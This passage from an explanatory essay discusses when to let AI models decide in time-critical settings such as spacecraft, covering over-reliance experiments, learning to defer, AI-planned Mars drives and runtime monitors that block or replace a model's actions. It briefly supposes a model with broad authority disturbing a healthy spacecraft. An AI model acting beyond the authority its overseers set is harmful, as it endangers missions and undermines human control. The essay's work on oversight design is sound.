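In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute sessions with and without the clocks. Those who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared, which blurred the comparison. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore assigned each of 316 people to a single 20-minute session, either with clocks or without:

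| Advice | Score without / with clocks | Seconds per answer without / with clocks | Over-reliance without / with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| With the question | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Over-reliance here is how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

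Advice helped most under time pressure, when people without it scored well below the AI and those with it scored slightly above. But people who saw the advice with the question copied far more of the flawed recommendations when they were in a hurry. Their scores stayed high partly because half of those recommendations still earned half a point. Copying flawed advice could do much more harm in a go/no-go decision, which rarely has a second-best answer.

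Withholding the advice until people had given an answer reduced copying, but it added 14 seconds per alien and did not significantly improve the score. An operator with a minute to decide might accept that delay, but one with five seconds would have to see the advice at once, the arrangement that produced the most copying.

People who copied many flawed recommendations in the first ten minutes also tended to copy many in the last ten. When Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves, the half that copied less did better than both the AI and unaided people. Some of this difference is built into the comparison, since copying a bad answer lowers the score, but much the same pattern appeared when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the rest. In the mixed group, the heavier copiers scored 55 per cent on hard questions when they saw the advice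 immediately and 70 per cent when they saw it later. Employers could look for this tendency in training and give operators who show it more practice at rejecting bad advice.

The participants solved puzzles with all the information in front of them, and no one was in danger. Trained operators might notice more errors, or fear might make them copy the system's advice more often. The first experiment also found no significant rise in over-reliance under time pressure. Later research does little to settle these questions. Wang and colleagues found that many studies of human-agent teams neglect how the teams adapt, although teams must adapt to unforeseen problems in an emergency.

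### Learning when to ask

A model can also make most decisions itself and pass the rest to a person. In a method called learning to defer, engineers train the model to choose which cases to pass on. They use past cases that record both the correct answer and a human's decision, so the model can learn where the human does better. This is more useful than passing on every case the model is uncertain about, because some of those cases are just as hard for the human.

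For a case *x*, the basic rule is to defer when

*L*ₘ(*x*) > *L*ₕ(*x*) + *c*,

where *L*ₘ is the model's expected loss, *L*ₕ is the human's, and *c* is the cost of asking. In an office, *c* may be a few minutes of someone's time. Near a deadline, it also includes the risk that no answer arrives in time.

Suppose a wrong decision means a loss of 100 units. The operator from the earlier examples is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so her expected loss is 2. If she misses the deadline, the model decides after all, but acting late adds another 20 units. For a case in which the model has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, its expected loss is 10, and the cost of asking depends on the time available:

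| Time to answer | Chance that she answers | Cost of asking | Model should ask if its chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 85% | 4.2 | 5.5% |
| 2.5 seconds | 36% | 17.9 | 38% |

With 5 seconds to decide, the model should ask the operator, because 10 is more than 2 + 4.2. With 2.5 seconds, it should decide alone, even though the operator's judgment is five times as reliable as its own. A model trained without a deadline would ask too often in an emergency.

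A related approach controls when a person sees advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Noti and Chen, who trained a system to show its prediction of whether an offender would reoffend only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person. This improved their joint performance. But showing advice only some of the time may lead people to copy more flawed advice, as people without clocks did in the alien experiment.

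The rule for deferring depends on estimates that are likely to be worst in an emergency. If the model's true chance of error is 40 per cent but its own estimate is 2 per cent, it won't defer to the human even with 5 seconds available. There may also be few past emergencies from which to estimate how well the human decides. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs, such as a combination of readings outside the range of the training data, would help, and should trigger a request to the human or a safe default even when the model's confidence is high. The check will still miss some unfamiliar cases that look ordinary.

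### AI-planned drives on Mars, and a plan for a spacecraft without commands

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, explains in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It then laid out waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL engineers tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

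JPL describes the routes as planned by AI without human route planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers made minor changes. Photographs taken from the ground, which the model had not received, showed them sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. The model had also reviewed and revised its own waypoints, but the engineers' approval was valuable because they had information that the model lacked and could not have obtained by reviewing its own work.

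The drives show that a model can draft a usable route. They don't test a decision under time pressure, since the engineers could take as long as they needed, and the rover's own software could steer around obstacles between waypoints. The engineers estimate that the method will halve their route-planning time, but two drives are too few to confirm this.

Some learned models already control spacecraft directly. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, sent a neural network to a small satellite in orbit, where it controlled the satellite's orientation without human intervention. This is continuous control rather than a go/no-go decision.

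AstroForge, an American company that hopes to mine asteroids, wants to go much further. Wall (2026), in *'Without a single command from the ground'*, reports that the company plans to launch a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in 2027. After separating from its rocket, the spacecraft is meant to complete its whole mission without instructions from Earth. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that AstroForge's AI model, Solo, is to work on top of conventional flight software, monitoring about 2,500 sensors for anomalies and deciding what to do next. Solo will also operate a NASA instrument for studying the Sun, and the spacecraft will still send data to Earth.

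AstroForge plans to try Solo first on another spacecraft, the 200 kg DeepSpace-2. Solo will analyse live data and propose decisions on that flight, but engineers will keep control and the proposals will have no effect. Clubic expected DeepSpace-2 to launch at the end of 2026, alongside a lunar lander called IM-3. Foust (2026) reports in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that IM-3 has slipped into 2027. If DeepSpace-2 still shares that launch, AstroForge will have less time to learn from the trial before Autonomy-1 flies. It might have to choose between delaying Autonomy-1 and flying it untested, in which case it should delay.

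### Monitors and permitted actions

If engineers cannot verify a learned model, they can put a monitor between it and the controls. When the model proposes an action, the monitor predicts the action's effect, compares it with written limits, and either allows the action or substitutes a safe response. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the safe response, which can be far simpler than the model.

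*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) proposes a spacecraft controller of this type. One part translates plain-language instructions into a formal plan, and a verified "runtime shield" limits what the learned parts can do. Shojaei reasons that rule-based systems are certifiable but brittle, while learned ones are capable but hard to verify.

Shield AI has tried a similar arrangement in orbit. The company's AI pilot, Hivemind, managed a satellite's imaging, battery, pointing and health checks during 24-hour tests, according to SmallSat News (2026). The satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands after separate software had validated them. The head of the company that made this software says it uses an onboard model of the spacecraft and its surroundings to check decisions before they take effect (Shield AI, 2026). To judge the software, one would also need to know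 how many commands it blocked and how many of those were harmless.

A monitor can check only for hazards that someone has described. It also has to consider the combined effect of actions, since taking 50 photographs can drain the battery even if each one uses an acceptable amount of power. A monitor that can only block actions cannot protect against the dangers of doing nothing, so it may also need the authority to start a protective action.

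Engineers can limit the model further by giving it a short list of permitted actions. A rover's model might be allowed to stop, take pictures or drive up to 5 metres over ground that people have already checked, but not to use the emergency battery. It could still choose badly, but only among actions that its operators had accepted in advance. But an unforeseen fault may require an action that is not on the list.

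A learned model can be allowed to order a stop but not to prevent one. On the engine test stand, a written vibration limit could always shut the engine down, and the model could order additional shutdowns but never cancel one. Suppose the written rule catches 90 of every 100 faults and the model catches 70 per cent of the rest, so that together they catch 97. If the rule wrongly stops 1 healthy run in 100 and the model another 5, needless shutdowns rise from 1 to 6 per cent. That is a good trade-off on a test stand, but a bad one on a crewed rocket during ascent, where shutting down a healthy engine is dangerous.

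### How few emergencies a trial contains

The main weakness of a shadow trial, such as the one planned for DeepSpace-2, is that it is likely to include very few emergencies.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. A model that makes no mistakes in 300 cases could therefore have a failure rate of 1 per cent. By the exact formula, two successful drives on Mars are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent, and engineers had checked those routes.

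Suppose a model makes 10,000 routine decisions correctly during a shadow flight and also responds correctly to three anomalies. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.03 per cent for routine decisions but 63 per cent for anomalies. Combining the two would make the model look very safe because almost all the cases are routine. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for anomalies, engineers would need the model to handle about 3,000 of them without a failure, which would take about 1,000 such flights. If they retrained the model along the way, they could not simply add the earlier cases to the later ones.

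The trial also won't show what would have followed from Solo's decisions when the engineers disagree with them, because the spacecraft will do what the engineers decide. The next problem Solo faces will then start from a situation that the engineers created. Simulations can play out both choices, but again only for faults that somebody has foreseen.

High average ability does not fill this gap. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is much shorter. Even then it fails one task in five, and few people would give a rocket's destruct system to a decider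 that unreliable.

The length of task a model can handle can drop steeply as the required reliability rises. A hypothetical model might succeed at 10-hour tasks half the time and at 1-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the length of the task doubles. On that assumption, the model would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 17 seconds, and 99.9 per cent only on tasks of less than half a second. This extrapolation is too long to take literally, and a model built for one narrow decision may be far more reliable than a general one. But its reliability at that decision needs to be tested directly, because success at long tasks does not establish it.

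### The case for giving models more authority

These limits have to be weighed against those of written rules and human plans, which also fail in unexpected conditions. NASA describes a spacecraft that passed through the edge of the Van Allen radiation belts because recent space weather had made the belt swell. Planners on the ground had scheduled the spacecraft's commands weeks earlier and could not have predicted the pass. An onboard system called MEDOS detected the radiation as it happened and worked out a response. MEDOS may not have been a learned model, but the case shows the advantage of deciding on the spot with current data.

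Learning from data can also capture hazards that are hard to write down. Perseverance's navigation software builds a map of heights from its cameras and looks for a path that is geometrically safe. The software has driven most of the rover's journey, but the shape of the ground does not fully show where the wheels will slip. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model trained on data from 45 km of the rover's driving, including measurements of tilt and slip, to judge which ground the rover can cross. The researchers then used the model without retraining on a similar rover on Earth, which is a useful test in unfamiliar surroundings. However, the rover's drivers avoid the most dangerous ground, so the model has little data on it.

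Speed and staffing also matter. Clubic reports that about a hundred operators worked on OSIRIS-REx in eight-hour shifts, which would be hard to repeat for many spacecraft. Boeing, which has put a prototype language model on space-grade hardware, argues that onboard AI could recognise situations and carry out "limited, verified responses" without engineers programming each one. This is Boeing's hope for its own product, but a modest one, because the model would only choose among responses that people had already checked.

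The argument for delegation is strongest when neither a person nor a written rule can help. Suppose a spacecraft is out of contact, has a fault that no rule covers, and has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving in safe mode. A model that raised that chance to 60 per cent would double it, although the same reliability would be unacceptable in a destruct system.

Such a case is hard to recognise. A broken sensor can look like a new kind of fault, and a model with broad authority might respond by disturbing a healthy spacecraft. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the written fault protection act first, and giving the model authority only if that protection fails and the spacecraft cannot safely wait for contact. By then, the model's mistakes could do little additional harm.
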